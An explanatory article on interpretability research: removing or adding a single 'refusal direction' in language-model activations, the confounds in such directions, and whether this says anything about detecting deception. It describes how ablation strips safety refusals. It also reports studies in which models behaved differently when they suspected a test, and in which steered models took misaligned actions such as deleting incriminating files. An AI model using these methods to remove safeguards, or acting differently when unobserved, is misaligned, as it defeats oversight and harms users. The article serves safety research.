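# What single-direction mediation shows about general safety-relevant cognition

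## Directions in a language model and the inference drawn from them

A large language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its reply from them. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how models produce their behaviour, often look for directions, which are patterns across those numbers whose strength varies between prompts. The best-known example is refusal. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and in 2024 researchers traced this behaviour to a single direction in each of a range of open models.

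Single-direction mediation of refusal is the finding that deleting one direction from a model's activations stops it from refusing harmful requests, while adding that direction makes it refuse harmless ones. The finding matters for safety more widely because developers could monitor a trait such as deceptiveness in one place if it depended on a shared variable, but no single detector would catch it if it were spread over many unrelated mechanisms.

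One could go further and conclude that the model holds a general concept at that spot, that it reuses the concept wherever it applies, and that deception would appear in the model in the same way. Judging that conclusion requires understanding what the researchers delete and what a deletion can reveal.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it maintains one long vector, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a communication channel. Each layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in; the vector itself does no processing. So at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and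 everything earlier layers have added, and what one layer adds stays until another subtracts it. At the first layer the vector encodes little more than the identity of the token. After the last layer, multiplying the vector by a fixed matrix yields a score for every token the model might produce next, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains.

The activation vector has hundreds of coordinates in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage and colleagues point out that no single coordinate is special, because rotating the whole space, and the matrices that interact with it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions rather than individual coordinates. A direction is a unit vector r, which has length one and can involve thousands of coordinates. The component of an activation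 x along r is the dot product r·x, a single number.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that directions in a language model can represent meaningful features. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features that way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, represent the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. The weak version survives partly because it is so hard to refute, since a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in question. Lee and colleagues propose limiting each claim to one model, one layer, one feature and one set of test inputs. An argument that uses results on refusal to draw conclusions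 about deception changes the feature and the inputs, and usually the model as well.

### Three operations in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream had only two coordinates. Two harmful requests produce the activations (10, 5) and (2, 11), and two harmless ones produce (7, 1) and (−1, 7). Neither coordinate alone separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones, because their ranges overlap on both.

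The difference in means is the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on the other. Here the averages are (6, 8) for the harmful requests and (3, 4) for the harmless ones, so the difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction r = (0.6, 0.8). Both harmful requests have a component of 10 along r and both harmless ones have a component of 5, so the two sets no longer overlap.

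Directional ablation subtracts from an activation its component along r:

x' = x − r(r·x)

For the harmful request at (10, 5), r·x is 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. Ablation subtracts ten times r, or (6, 8), which leaves (4, −3), the part of the vector at right angles to r. For the harmless request at (7, 1), the component is 5, so ablation subtracts (3, 4) and also leaves (4, −3). The two requests could then no longer be distinguished from this vector in any later layer. In a real model, with thousands of other dimensions, a harmful and a harmless request would normally still differ after ablation.

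Ablation sets the activation's component along the direction to 0, but the component for harmless requests was 5. Ablating a harmful request therefore gives the component a value that neither kind of prompt had produced, rather than the value for a harmless request.

Steering instead adds a multiple of the direction, x + αr. With α = 5, the harmless request at (7, 1) moves to (10, 5), the activation of the first harmful request. With α = 50, it moves to (37, 41), far from any activation in the example. A model's response to so large a change would be weak evidence about how it ordinarily works.

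All of this is arithmetic. The word "harmful" comes only from how someone sorted the prompts into two groups, and the direction is named after that sorting.

### What the 2024 post proposed

Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, first tried to find the circuit behind refusal, meaning the particular neurons and attention heads that carry it out, but found only its rough outlines. They then turned to a higher-level explanation, hypothesizing that many different harmful instructions all lead the model to express one intermediate feature, and that once this feature is in the residual stream the model writes in a sort of refusing mode. A caption in the post calls it "a single bottleneck feature that mediates all refusals". If the hypothesis is right, erasing the feature should block refusal and injecting it should induce refusal. Both happened in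 open models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

A bottleneck, in this sense, is a low-dimensional signal through which the results of a larger computation must pass to affect behaviour. For example, cutting the wire between an alarm panel and its bell silences the bell whatever set off the alarm, even though fires are detected elsewhere in the system.

In their limitations passage, Arditi and colleagues make no claim about what the directions represent. They use the name "refusal direction" for convenience, and allow that the direction may stand for "harm" or "danger", or "even something non-interpretable". They did not fully understand how the model computes the direction from harmful text, or how the direction then leads to a written refusal. They thought a better method might extract a cleaner direction. They were also unsure that the pattern would hold in future models, and later papers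 support that doubt. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that one direction separates refusal from general ability less cleanly in models that reason at length before answering. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports no single direction that coherently removes refusal from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B.

The broader reading came partly from what the field already believed. One of the supervisors of the 2024 work later recalled that even then it was "standard wisdom" that most concepts are single directions. The post itself left it to future work to determine whether other behaviours instilled by fine-tuning are also mediated by a single direction.

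The question is pressing for deception because misalignment is hardest to correct when a model conceals it, as Anthropic observed in a 2026 post on lie detection. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, a 2025 post, uses the refusal direction as its example of a "simple correspondence", where one variable inside the network matches one mental state that people ascribe to the model. But a state might instead consist of several simpler states, or the network might implement it redundantly, with a different mechanism for each way of phrasing a question. There might also be no variable that matches the state, as in a chess program whose "knowledge" that one move beats another exists only in the running of its search. Strategic deception may be composite, since it seems to require a model of the world, of oneself and of the listener, along with a lasting goal. It seems right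 to start from the view, which one of the post's writers expressed in a comment under it, that simple correspondences may exist for some states of interest but shouldn't be assumed for all of them.

### Five claims inside one inference

The inference runs from "ablating one direction removes X" to "X is a general concept that the model reuses". It contains five claims:

1. The behaviour stopped on the tested prompts.
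2. The model needed what the direction carries (necessity).
3. The direction carries a concept and not merely a command to act.
4. The same direction serves other tasks and situations (reuse).
5. Nothing else in the network can produce the behaviour (completeness).

People easily confuse decoding a behaviour, changing it by intervention, and finding its mechanism. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half were worded in a way that could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. They attribute this more to the young field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. In their refusal example, if activations predict refusal, this shows only that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If changing the activations changes refusal, this shows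 that intervening there works under the tested conditions, but not that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism.

An ablation experiment can show directly that a behaviour stopped, given a sensible measure and some controls. The measure needs care because a model that outputs gibberish also fails to refuse. In the GPT-OSS-20B experiments, one candidate direction removed refusal in 88 per cent of cases, but only by making the text incoherent.

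A feature is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if supplying it produces the behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, treats ablation as evidence of necessity only on a particular distribution of prompts, because another feature might compensate on other prompts. It treats steering as evidence of sufficiency only in a particular context, and notes that steering may bypass the computation that would normally have produced the feature.

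Even on the tested prompts, a successful edit can wrongly suggest that the model needed the edited direction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of a method for splitting activations into learned features, describes a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues. Their direction mixed two components, one that tracks a concept but cannot affect the output, and another that can affect the output but is normally inactive. They were copying activations between runs, but the same arithmetic applies to ablation. Suppose the first coordinate tracks harmfulness but no later layer reads it, while the second is always zero but would affect later layers if it changed. A harmful request gives (4, 0). Ablating the diagonal direction, roughly (0.71, 0.71), leaves (2, −2). This changes the second coordinate, which the model was not using, from 0 to −2, and behaviour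 may change for that reason alone. A direction computed as a difference in means is less prone to this problem, because a coordinate that is zero on both sets of prompts adds nothing to the difference. One can also replace the component along the direction with its value from another ordinary prompt, instead of with zero. In the earlier example, that moves the harmful request from (10, 5) to (7, 1), which is an activation the model does produce.

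Joshi and colleagues set a stricter standard for necessity than most. They treat it as a counterfactual about a particular prompt: without this component, the output would have been different. They argue that establishing this requires an explicit model of what else stays fixed. Part of this is easy in a neural network, since one can run the same prompt with and without the edit. But comparing the two runs does not show whether the edit removed all of the target concept and nothing else. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists full removal of the target concept among the assumptions that papers in the field tend to leave undeclared.

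Ablation and steering provide almost no evidence about whether the direction carries a concept, such as harmfulness, or a command to refuse, because removing either one would stop the refusal and adding either one would start it. In a footnote, Arditi and colleagues liken their feature to a "high-level action feature", which suggests a command. The relevant evidence comes from cases where a model answers a harmful request or declines a harmless one. They cite one such case from earlier work by Zou and colleagues on the model Vicuna 13B. Directions for harmfulness still classified requests accurately after the researchers appended text that lowered the rate of refusal, so in that model a signal for harm could be present without a refusal.

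Labels can also mislead. When researchers trained linear probes (linear classifiers that read a property from activations) on a network that had learned the board game Othello, the probes separated black stones from white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. Probes that separated "my" stones from "your" stones reached 99 per cent. The labels that seemed natural to the researchers fit the network poorly. Even when a label fits well, Lee and colleagues stress that it takes an intervention to establish whether anything downstream uses the property.

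One way to test whether a model reuses a direction across tasks is to take the direction from one task, apply the same edit in another, and see whether behaviour changes as it should if the direction represents the supposed concept. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind, in which researchers replaced Claude's internal pattern for "France" with the one for "China", using the identical edit on four questions. The answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit would have changed one answer at most. In a second experiment, the researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French". Claude then named the language as French and offered Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in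 fluent Spanish. The model therefore used a shared representation of the language to name it and to choose an author, but relied on a separate route to continue the passage.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different types of refusal have different directions with a substantial common component. This is a limited form of reuse, across reasons for refusing. The reuse would be broader if the same component also affected, for example, the model's answer when asked whether a request is dangerous.

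Completeness is the hardest of the five to support because it is a claim that something does not exist. When researchers ablate the components of a transformer that normally do a job, others that had been idle may partly take it over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies this in a well-known circuit for identifying the indirect object of a sentence. It proves that measurements of single components in the intact model can be insufficient to tell a perfectly dormant backup from a component unrelated to the task. It proposes measuring each component's importance twice, once with the primary circuit present and once with it removed, and looking for components whose importance grows when the circuit is removed.

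If ablating a direction stops a model from refusing, then no backup mechanism restored refusal on the prompts tested. This is evidence against a backup mechanism, and it gets stronger as the prompts grow more varied. However, it does not rule out a second mechanism that responds only to circumstances missing from the test set, and for deception those circumstances may be the ones that matter.

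## Experiments that remove or add one direction

The claim that one direction mediates refusal rests on a particular set of prompts, edits and measurements. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), the full paper version of the 2024 post, applies the same procedure to 13 open chat models from five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3.

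### Finding the vector

For each model, the researchers took 128 harmful instructions from public test collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. They recorded the residual stream on the formatting tokens between the user's request and the model's reply, when the model has processed the whole request but has not started its reply. They computed a difference in means for each combination of layer and token position. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidate vectors.

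To choose among the candidates, they tested each one on 32 more harmful prompts and 32 more harmless ones. Generating full replies for every candidate would have been slow, so they looked only at how the reply was likely to start. Each model tends to open its refusals with the same word, often "I". If p is the probability that the reply starts with that word, the log-odds of refusal are log(p / (1 − p)), which are positive when a refusal is more likely than not and negative when it is less likely.

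Of the candidates that met three conditions, the one selected was the one whose ablation pushed the average log-odds on harmful prompts lowest. Adding the direction had to bring the average log-odds on harmless prompts above 0. Ablating it had to leave the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. It also could not come from the last fifth of the layers. Directions there can correspond almost directly to particular output words, so ablating one might stop refusals merely by preventing the model from writing "I".

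The researchers then tested the winning vector on new prompts. They ablated it at every layer and token while the model answered 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a set that covers ten categories such as fraud and disinformation. For the opposite test, they added the vector only at the layer it came from while the model answered 100 harmless Alpaca instructions. They added the difference in means at its full length, equivalent to adding 5r in the two-coordinate example.

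A reply counted as a refusal if it contained any of twelve stock phrases, such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". Because a reply can avoid those phrases and still be harmless, a second model, Llama Guard 2, classified the content as safe or unsafe. The two measures sometimes disagree. For example, when asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, Llama-3 70B with the direction removed replied that there is none, and this reply was neither a refusal nor harmful.

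Without any edit, the models refused nearly all of the harmful requests and typically answered the harmless ones. Ablation lowered the refusal rates and let unsafe replies through, and addition made the models refuse harmless requests. The scores from the selection stage give an idea of how much the strength of the effect varied. Here they are for the largest model in each family, converted from average log-odds to probabilities:

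| Model | Chance of a refusal opening on harmful prompts, direction ablated | Chance of a refusal opening on harmless prompts, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B | 1.4% | 87% |
| Yi 34B | under 0.01% | 87% |
| Gemma 7B | under 0.01% | 99.9% |
| Llama-2 70B | 1.0% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.04% | 53% |

These figures measure only the first word of the reply, and they come from the same prompts used to select the vector, so they probably overstate its effects. Ablation worked strongly in all five models, but in Llama-3 70B adding the direction made refusal only slightly more likely than not. Such a vector could still be selected because the selection rule maximised the effect of ablation and set only a minimum for the effect of addition.

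### Choosing a vector by its effect

The vector was selected, and named the "refusal direction", for its effect on refusal. The test is not circular, because a vector that had worked on 32 prompts by luck would probably have failed on 100 new ones. But the result shows only that at least one of the candidates in each model controls refusal on prompts of this kind. Arditi and colleagues likewise call their result "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how to extract such directions. Other candidates, such as those from neighbouring layers, might have worked nearly as well.

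Selecting vectors by their effect also favours bottlenecks. It would choose a vector that tracked harmfulness poorly over one that tracked it perfectly if the first had more influence on the opening words of the reply. Excluding the last layers reduces this problem but does not remove it. The selected vector came from about a quarter of the way through the network in Llama-2 70B and more than three-quarters of the way through in Qwen 72B, so vectors with the same name may belong to different stages of the computation.

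The researchers also used the log-odds to filter their prompts, dropping harmful instructions that a model was likely to answer and harmless ones that it was likely to refuse. This makes the measurement of refusal cleaner, but it removes the prompts that could distinguish a signal that represents harm from one that causes refusal.

### Necessity on a hundred prompts

The paper calls the direction "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". The evidence of necessity is good for the tested prompts, because refusals became much rarer once the direction was removed. But a hundred prompts cannot establish that the direction is necessary for the model as a whole, which would mean that no request, in any wording or setting, could produce a refusal without it.

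Part of the gap is statistical. A model that refuses none of the 100 requests after ablation could still have a true refusal rate of around 3 per cent on such requests, since a model with that rate would refuse none of them about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). This bound applies only to prompts of the same sort, which are short and openly harmful, and not to others, such as requests that a model declines for reasons other than harm.

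Neuroscientists have long argued over a similar inference, that the effect of damaging a part reveals the part's function. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested it on a system that engineers fully understand, the processor of an early Atari games console. They simulated the chip and disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time, checking whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining few hundred were necessary for only one game. Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to conclude that such a transistor is specific to that game, because transistors implement simple functions, such as adders, that one game happens to use and another does not. They add that lesions would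 be more informative if the experimenter could get the chip to perform a single function in isolation. Likewise, a direction that a model needs for refusing harmful requests might carry a more basic quantity that other, untested behaviours also use.

Removing the refusal direction lowered scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic by less than 1 per cent on average. But it lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points in all 13 models. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA's questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to the kind that models refuse. If that explains the drop, the direction affects how a model answers as well as whether it answers.

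### What an induced refusal reveals

Producing a behavior by adding a direction is weak evidence about what the direction represents, because many different signals could produce the same behavior. A model might decline to write a speech because the added vector represents a harmful request, a hostile user or a missing ability, or because it just makes the reply begin with "I cannot". Counting stock refusal phrases would record a success in each case.

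In one example, Gemma 7B with the direction added refused to list three health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous without proper guidance. This response would be expected if the direction represents harm, but also if it is a command to refuse, because a model that has begun a refusal has to continue it somehow, and refusals in its training data presumably often cite danger.

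An observation that involved no edit to the activations is more informative. The researchers took 128 harmful requests and appended a string of text that stops Qwen 1.8B from refusing. The component along the refusal direction dropped to roughly the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The requests were as harmful as before, so in this model the direction tracked refusal more closely than harm. By contrast, the harmfulness directions that Zou and colleagues found in Vicuna could still be used to identify harmful requests when refusals had become rarer. The string also drew the attention of the relevant parts of the Qwen network away from the request, so the model may not have detected the harm. The result therefore doesn't establish that the Qwen direction is purely a command to refuse, and it comes from one string in one small model.

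### Random directions as a control

Ablating a direction alters the activations at every layer, and perhaps any alteration that broad would change the behaviour. The usual control is to ablate a random direction and check that the behaviour persists. Jalal-Kamali (August 2026) applied this control in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, a study of a milder behaviour than refusal.

The experiment measured how often Llama-3.3-70B asked a clarifying question instead of answering. The prompts were ordinary requests that called for a mildly wrong tone or emphasis, such as a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. A panel of language models labelled the replies by vote. Llama asked a question on 42 of the 100 prompts.

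Jalal-Kamali split the prompts into two halves. On one half, the study computed the average activation for prompts that had drawn a question minus the average for the rest. It then ablated the resulting direction at all 80 layers while the model answered the other half, and repeated the experiment with the halves swapped. These are the numbers of clarifying questions in each set of 50 replies:

| Test | No edit | Computed direction ablated | Random direction ablated |
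|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Second | 23 | 5 | 23 |

In the first test, the edit switched Llama's reply from a question to an answer on 14 prompts and from an answer to a question on 2. In the second, it switched 18 from a question to an answer and none the other way. If the edit had only changed replies at random, both kinds of switch would have been equally likely, and a split as lopsided as 18 to 0 would occur about once in 130,000 experiments. The random edit changed the wording of 42 replies in the first test and 44 in the second, but it hardly ever changed whether Llama asked or answered.

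Ablating a random direction is a less demanding control than it sounds, because it barely changes the activation. In a space with d dimensions, a random direction captures on average only 1/d of an activation's squared length. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 dimensions, and a typical activation at the layer where Jalal-Kamali computed the direction has a length of about 12, so its component along a random direction is typically around 12/√8,192, or 0.13. A direction computed from real differences between prompts is likely to have a much larger component, so ablating it is a bigger edit. The control rules out that ablating just any direction would stop the questions, but not that an equally large edit along some other direction would. A stricter control would ablate a difference in means from an unrelated contrast, such as long prompts minus short ones.

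Llama asked 44 clarifying questions without an edit, and ablation removed 32 of them. A second mechanism could account for the other 12, but a simpler explanation is that the direction might be imprecise, since each estimate came from only 50 prompts. The two estimates had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions score close to 0. If each estimate consists of one true direction plus independent noise, ablating the estimate leaves 1 − 0.82, or 18 per cent, of the component along the true direction.

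Zero may also be the wrong value to set. In the two-coordinate example, harmless requests had a component of 5, and here the prompts that Llama answers straight away may have a component below zero. Jalal-Kamali's steering results fit this explanation. Subtracting 12 units of the direction at one layer eliminated clarifying questions on 50 test prompts. Adding 12 units raised their rate from 40 to 86 per cent, and smaller changes gave rates in between, in the expected order. These are strong interventions, because 12 units is about the length of the activation, but the replies stayed fluent.

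As with refusal, it is uncertain what the direction represents. Before Llama had written anything, a linear probe on its activations predicted whether it would ask a question with a balanced accuracy of 87 per cent (the average of the accuracies on prompts that led to a question and prompts that didn't). But a probe on a far smaller model's activations predicted Llama's behaviour on the same prompts with 72 per cent accuracy. Some requests are more ambiguous than others, and even a small model's activations reflect this. The ablated direction may therefore partly represent ambiguity in the request instead of a decision to ask about it.

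### Suppressing evaluation awareness in a production model

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is closer to the hidden states that matter for deception than refusals and clarifying questions are. Those are visible in a model's replies, whereas a model could recognise a test, not mention it, and behave better as a result. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's November 2026 models voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, which makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

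Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from 2025, describes an attempt to suppress evaluation awareness in a production model. The researchers steered in reverse, pushing the activations away from a chosen vector at every token, rather than ablating a direction. They tried 14 vectors. Ten were sparse autoencoder latents (learned features) with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four was the difference between the activations on a single pair of contrasting texts, such as one stating that the assistant is undergoing testing and one stating that it is talking with a user. The refusal direction, by contrast, was averaged over 128 prompts of each kind.

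The main test used 100 invented scenarios in which the model could misbehave, for example by deleting incriminating files while logging was off. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the situation looked like a test in over 80 per cent of cases, and it never took the misaligned action. Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made such remarks significantly less common, but the effect on behaviour was less consistent. With most vectors, the rate of misaligned actions stayed at 0 or rose to between 1 and 5 per cent, and the highest rate was 8 to 9 per cent. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 per cent of cases without steering.

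As a control, the researchers steered along ten random sparse autoencoder latents. This reduced the remarks by less and produced no misaligned actions at all. The control is stronger than random ablation, because steering adds a vector of a chosen length, and the random latents had the same length as the selected ones. (The four contrast vectors kept their own lengths, so the match is looser for them.)

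The results also depended on the scenario. On 50 prompts that tested for sabotage of research, the model remarked on the test every time, and suppression raised misaligned actions from none to one or a few. On a test about financial crimes, it did so in only 10 per cent of cases, and misaligned actions stayed at zero whichever vector the researchers suppressed. An earlier training version of the same model was more sensitive to suppression. Suppressing almost every vector eliminated its remarks, and its misconduct on the main test sometimes exceeded Claude Sonnet 4's.

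Many different vectors influenced what the model wrote about tests, but only some influenced what it did. This does not look like single-direction mediation. Anthropic suspects that evaluation awareness and the tendencies behind aligned behaviour are both complex and multidimensional. Some vectors might relate to recognising a test and others to mentioning it.

Even where conduct did change, evaluation awareness may not be the reason. A vector could mix awareness of tests with a disposition to behave ethically, so suppressing it would weaken both. Anthropic considers this unlikely, given what the contrasting texts contain, but cannot rule it out. Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one transcript, the steered model deleted the files without discussing the deletion, which is unusual when an unsteered model misbehaves on such prompts. The researchers tuned the steering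 strength to get the largest effects they could without seriously degrading the text, so here too they partly selected the intervention for its effect. Finally, recognising a test might improve conduct by reminding a model of its ethical principles rather than by leading it to behave strategically.

An intervention can also show that a vector can change behaviour, but not how much it matters in ordinary runs. Anthropic checked this on 1,000 unsteered replies from the earlier version of the model. Among replies that did not mention a test, the activations of four of the latents predicted misconduct better than chance, but only weakly, and they account for at most a small part of the variation.

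Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. According to results quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the "evaluation awareness" vectors modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful operator instructions, and had limited effects on other evaluations. Anthropic thought this might mean the model would assist misuse more readily in the real world than in tests. But it also suggested that wondering about a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the same suspicion would arise with real misusers. On that reading, the vectors are as much about suspicious requests as about tests, and the label "evaluation awareness" is too narrow.

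More recent evidence also suggests that recognising a test does not always affect a model's behaviour in the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a tool that translates activations into text. Researchers applied it to transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. In some, the decoded text described the situation as an evaluation, and the model behaved well without mentioning this. In others, the text described the environment as fake and the opportunity to take an unauthorised action as planted, and the model took the action anyway.

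## What an average difference between two sets of prompts can contain

The refusal direction and four of Anthropic's evaluation-awareness vectors are differences between activations on contrasting texts. Such a difference can contain the intended concept along with anything else that distinguishes the texts.

### Everything that differs on average

Suppose the activation on each prompt is a sum of features. Feature j has a fixed direction v_j, and a_j is the amount of it on a given prompt:

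x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

The average activation on a set of prompts is the same sum with the average amounts in place of the individual ones. Subtracting one set's average from the other's gives the difference in means:

d = Σ_j (average a_j in set one − average a_j in set two) v_j

Each feature enters in proportion to how much its average differs between the sets. Whether the feature affects the behaviour plays no part in the formula. If the harmful prompts mention computers more often than the harmless ones, a feature for computers enters d, even if the model would refuse just as often without it. (If activations are only roughly sums of features, the average difference in whatever is left over enters too.)

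The direction depends on both sets of prompts. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) computes directions for over a thousand concepts and treats each concept and its opposite as one unit, because pairing the same concept with a different opposite can give a different direction. Likewise, the "harmful minus harmless" direction depends on which harmless prompts a researcher picks.

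### Three features in one direction

Suppose a layer has three features at right angles to one another: harm, register (the style of wording) and the intention to refuse. All three average 0 on the harmless prompts. On the harmful prompts they average 4, 3 and 5, so the difference in means is (4, 3, 5). Dividing this by its length, √50, gives the direction r ≈ (0.57, 0.42, 0.71). The cosine similarity between r and the intention to refuse is 0.71.

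Suppose also that only the intention causes refusals. The direction still passes both of the usual tests. Adding the full difference to a harmless prompt raises the intention from 0 to 5, and ablating r from a typical harmful prompt leaves nothing of any feature. Yet half of r's squared length consists of harm and register. This matters on prompts where the three features come apart:

| Prompt | Harm, register, intention before ablation | After ablation |
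|---|---|---|
| Typical harmful prompt | (4, 3, 5) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Harmful prompt in a neutral register | (4, 0, 5) | (0.7, −2.5, 0.9) |
| Harmful prompt that the model would answer | (4, 3, 0) | (2, 1.5, −2.5) |
| Benign prompt that the model wrongly refuses | (0, 0, 5) | (−2, −1.5, 2.5) |

For the wrongly refused benign prompt, the component along r is 5 × 0.71, or about 3.5, and ablation subtracts (2, 1.5, 2.5). Half of the intention remains, which may be enough for a refusal. A researcher who saw that refusal might infer that the model has a second refusal mechanism, although this example has only one.

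*Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) describes a case of such mixing. It computed a difference in means for false refusals, using harmless prompts that sound harmful. Ablating this direction also weakened refusals of truly harmful requests, as one would expect if the contrasts for false and true refusals both contain an intention to refuse. After the researchers subtracted the part the two directions shared, ablation affected mainly the false refusals.

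### How prompt sets differ

Topic is the most obvious confound. Harmful test prompts are often about hacking, weapons or fraud, while a general collection such as Alpaca covers everyday subjects. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) decomposed an "unsafe" direction, the difference between unsafe and safe exchanges from a safety dataset. They trained a small sparse autoencoder on differences between individual activations, steered with each latent, and had a language model describe the effect. The resulting labels included cyberattacks, explosives, human trafficking, emotional manipulation and statements that a request is illegal. Because a language model wrote the labels and the researchers filtered them for consistency, the list shows that the direction is a mixture but does not give its exact composition. They found that the overall "unsafe" vector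 at the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B mostly represented cyberattacks.

Two sets of prompts can also differ in the register of the reply the model is about to give. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents to decompose a direction that separates refusals from wrong answers. It found seven latents for ways of speaking, including hedging, officialese, politeness and apology. Only one carried the causal effect, a latent that writes the opening word of the refusal, and it ranked only fourth in how well it distinguished refusals from wrong answers. This resembles the three-feature example, in that most of the direction consists of things that accompany the behaviour.

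The average difference can also include the form of an answer. If a model's errors fall mostly on one class of question, subtracting the average for errors from the average for successes also subtracts one class from the other. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a vector that was meant to capture logical reasoning but could, for this reason, act as a preference for one output label. Some of these confounds are easy to remove. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) randomised whether "A" or "B" was the positive answer to each multiple-choice question, so that "A" appears about equally often on both sides.

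An average difference between two sets of prompts can reflect their lengths, which are easy to overlook. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of behaviour rather than directions, the hand-written safe texts matched the harmful ones in topic and register but were about half as long, at 17 to 18 words against 33 to 34. Any feature that grows with length would enter a difference between such sets, whether or not length affects refusal. Length may well not affect refusal. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) found that it predicted refusal no better than chance in a setting where a small Qwen model refused 41 of 70 harmful prompts.

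*Refusal as a Single Direction in Qwen-1.8B-Chat*, a small personal replication, gives some idea of how sensitive the calculation is. It computed the refusal direction twice from the same requests, once with the prompts processed one at a time and once with them padded with filler tokens to a common length. The two versions had a cosine similarity above 0.9 at most layers, but only 0.69 at layer 8.

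Researchers often pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one to control for differences in topic, register and length. This helps if the harmless prompts match the harmful ones on those features, because the features then have equal averages in both sets and cancel. The pairing itself has no effect on the vector, because the average of the paired differences equals the difference of the averages, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out.

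Averaging over categories also hides how a feature is distributed among them. A feature with an amount of 10 in one category out of ten and 0 in the others contributes as much to the average as a feature with an amount of 1 in all ten. A feature that is positive in one category and negative in another can cancel out, and a feature that appears on one prompt in a thousand nearly vanishes.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* checked the topics within its 11 categories of refusal. The prompts covered 18 subject areas, the largest of which made up 12 per cent, and every category drew on many areas, so a single topic is unlikely to explain any one category's direction. But topic cancels out of the average difference only if the benign prompts have the same mix of subjects. If all the categories shared one benign set with a different mix, the remaining topic difference would be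 part of every direction and make the categories look more alike than they are.

### Experiments with matched prompts

Kwon separated harm from alarming vocabulary by sorting prompts into four groups of 120 and testing Qwen2.5-1.5B on them. The harm score comes from a linear probe, which had learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones:

| Prompts | Refused | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
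| Harmful, with alarming words | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, without alarming words | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless, with alarming words | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless, without alarming words | 8% | 0.035 |

Both harmful groups came from the same collection, so comparing them holds the source constant. Alarming words made no difference there, but the refusal rate was already 100 per cent without them, so they could not have raised it. SmolLM2, which refuses less readily, refused 66 per cent of harmful prompts with alarming words and 59 per cent of those without. The two harmless groups came from different collections, so the jump from 8 to 59 per cent between them is an upper bound on the effect of vocabulary. Harm seems to be the main cause of refusal in these models, and wording a lesser one.

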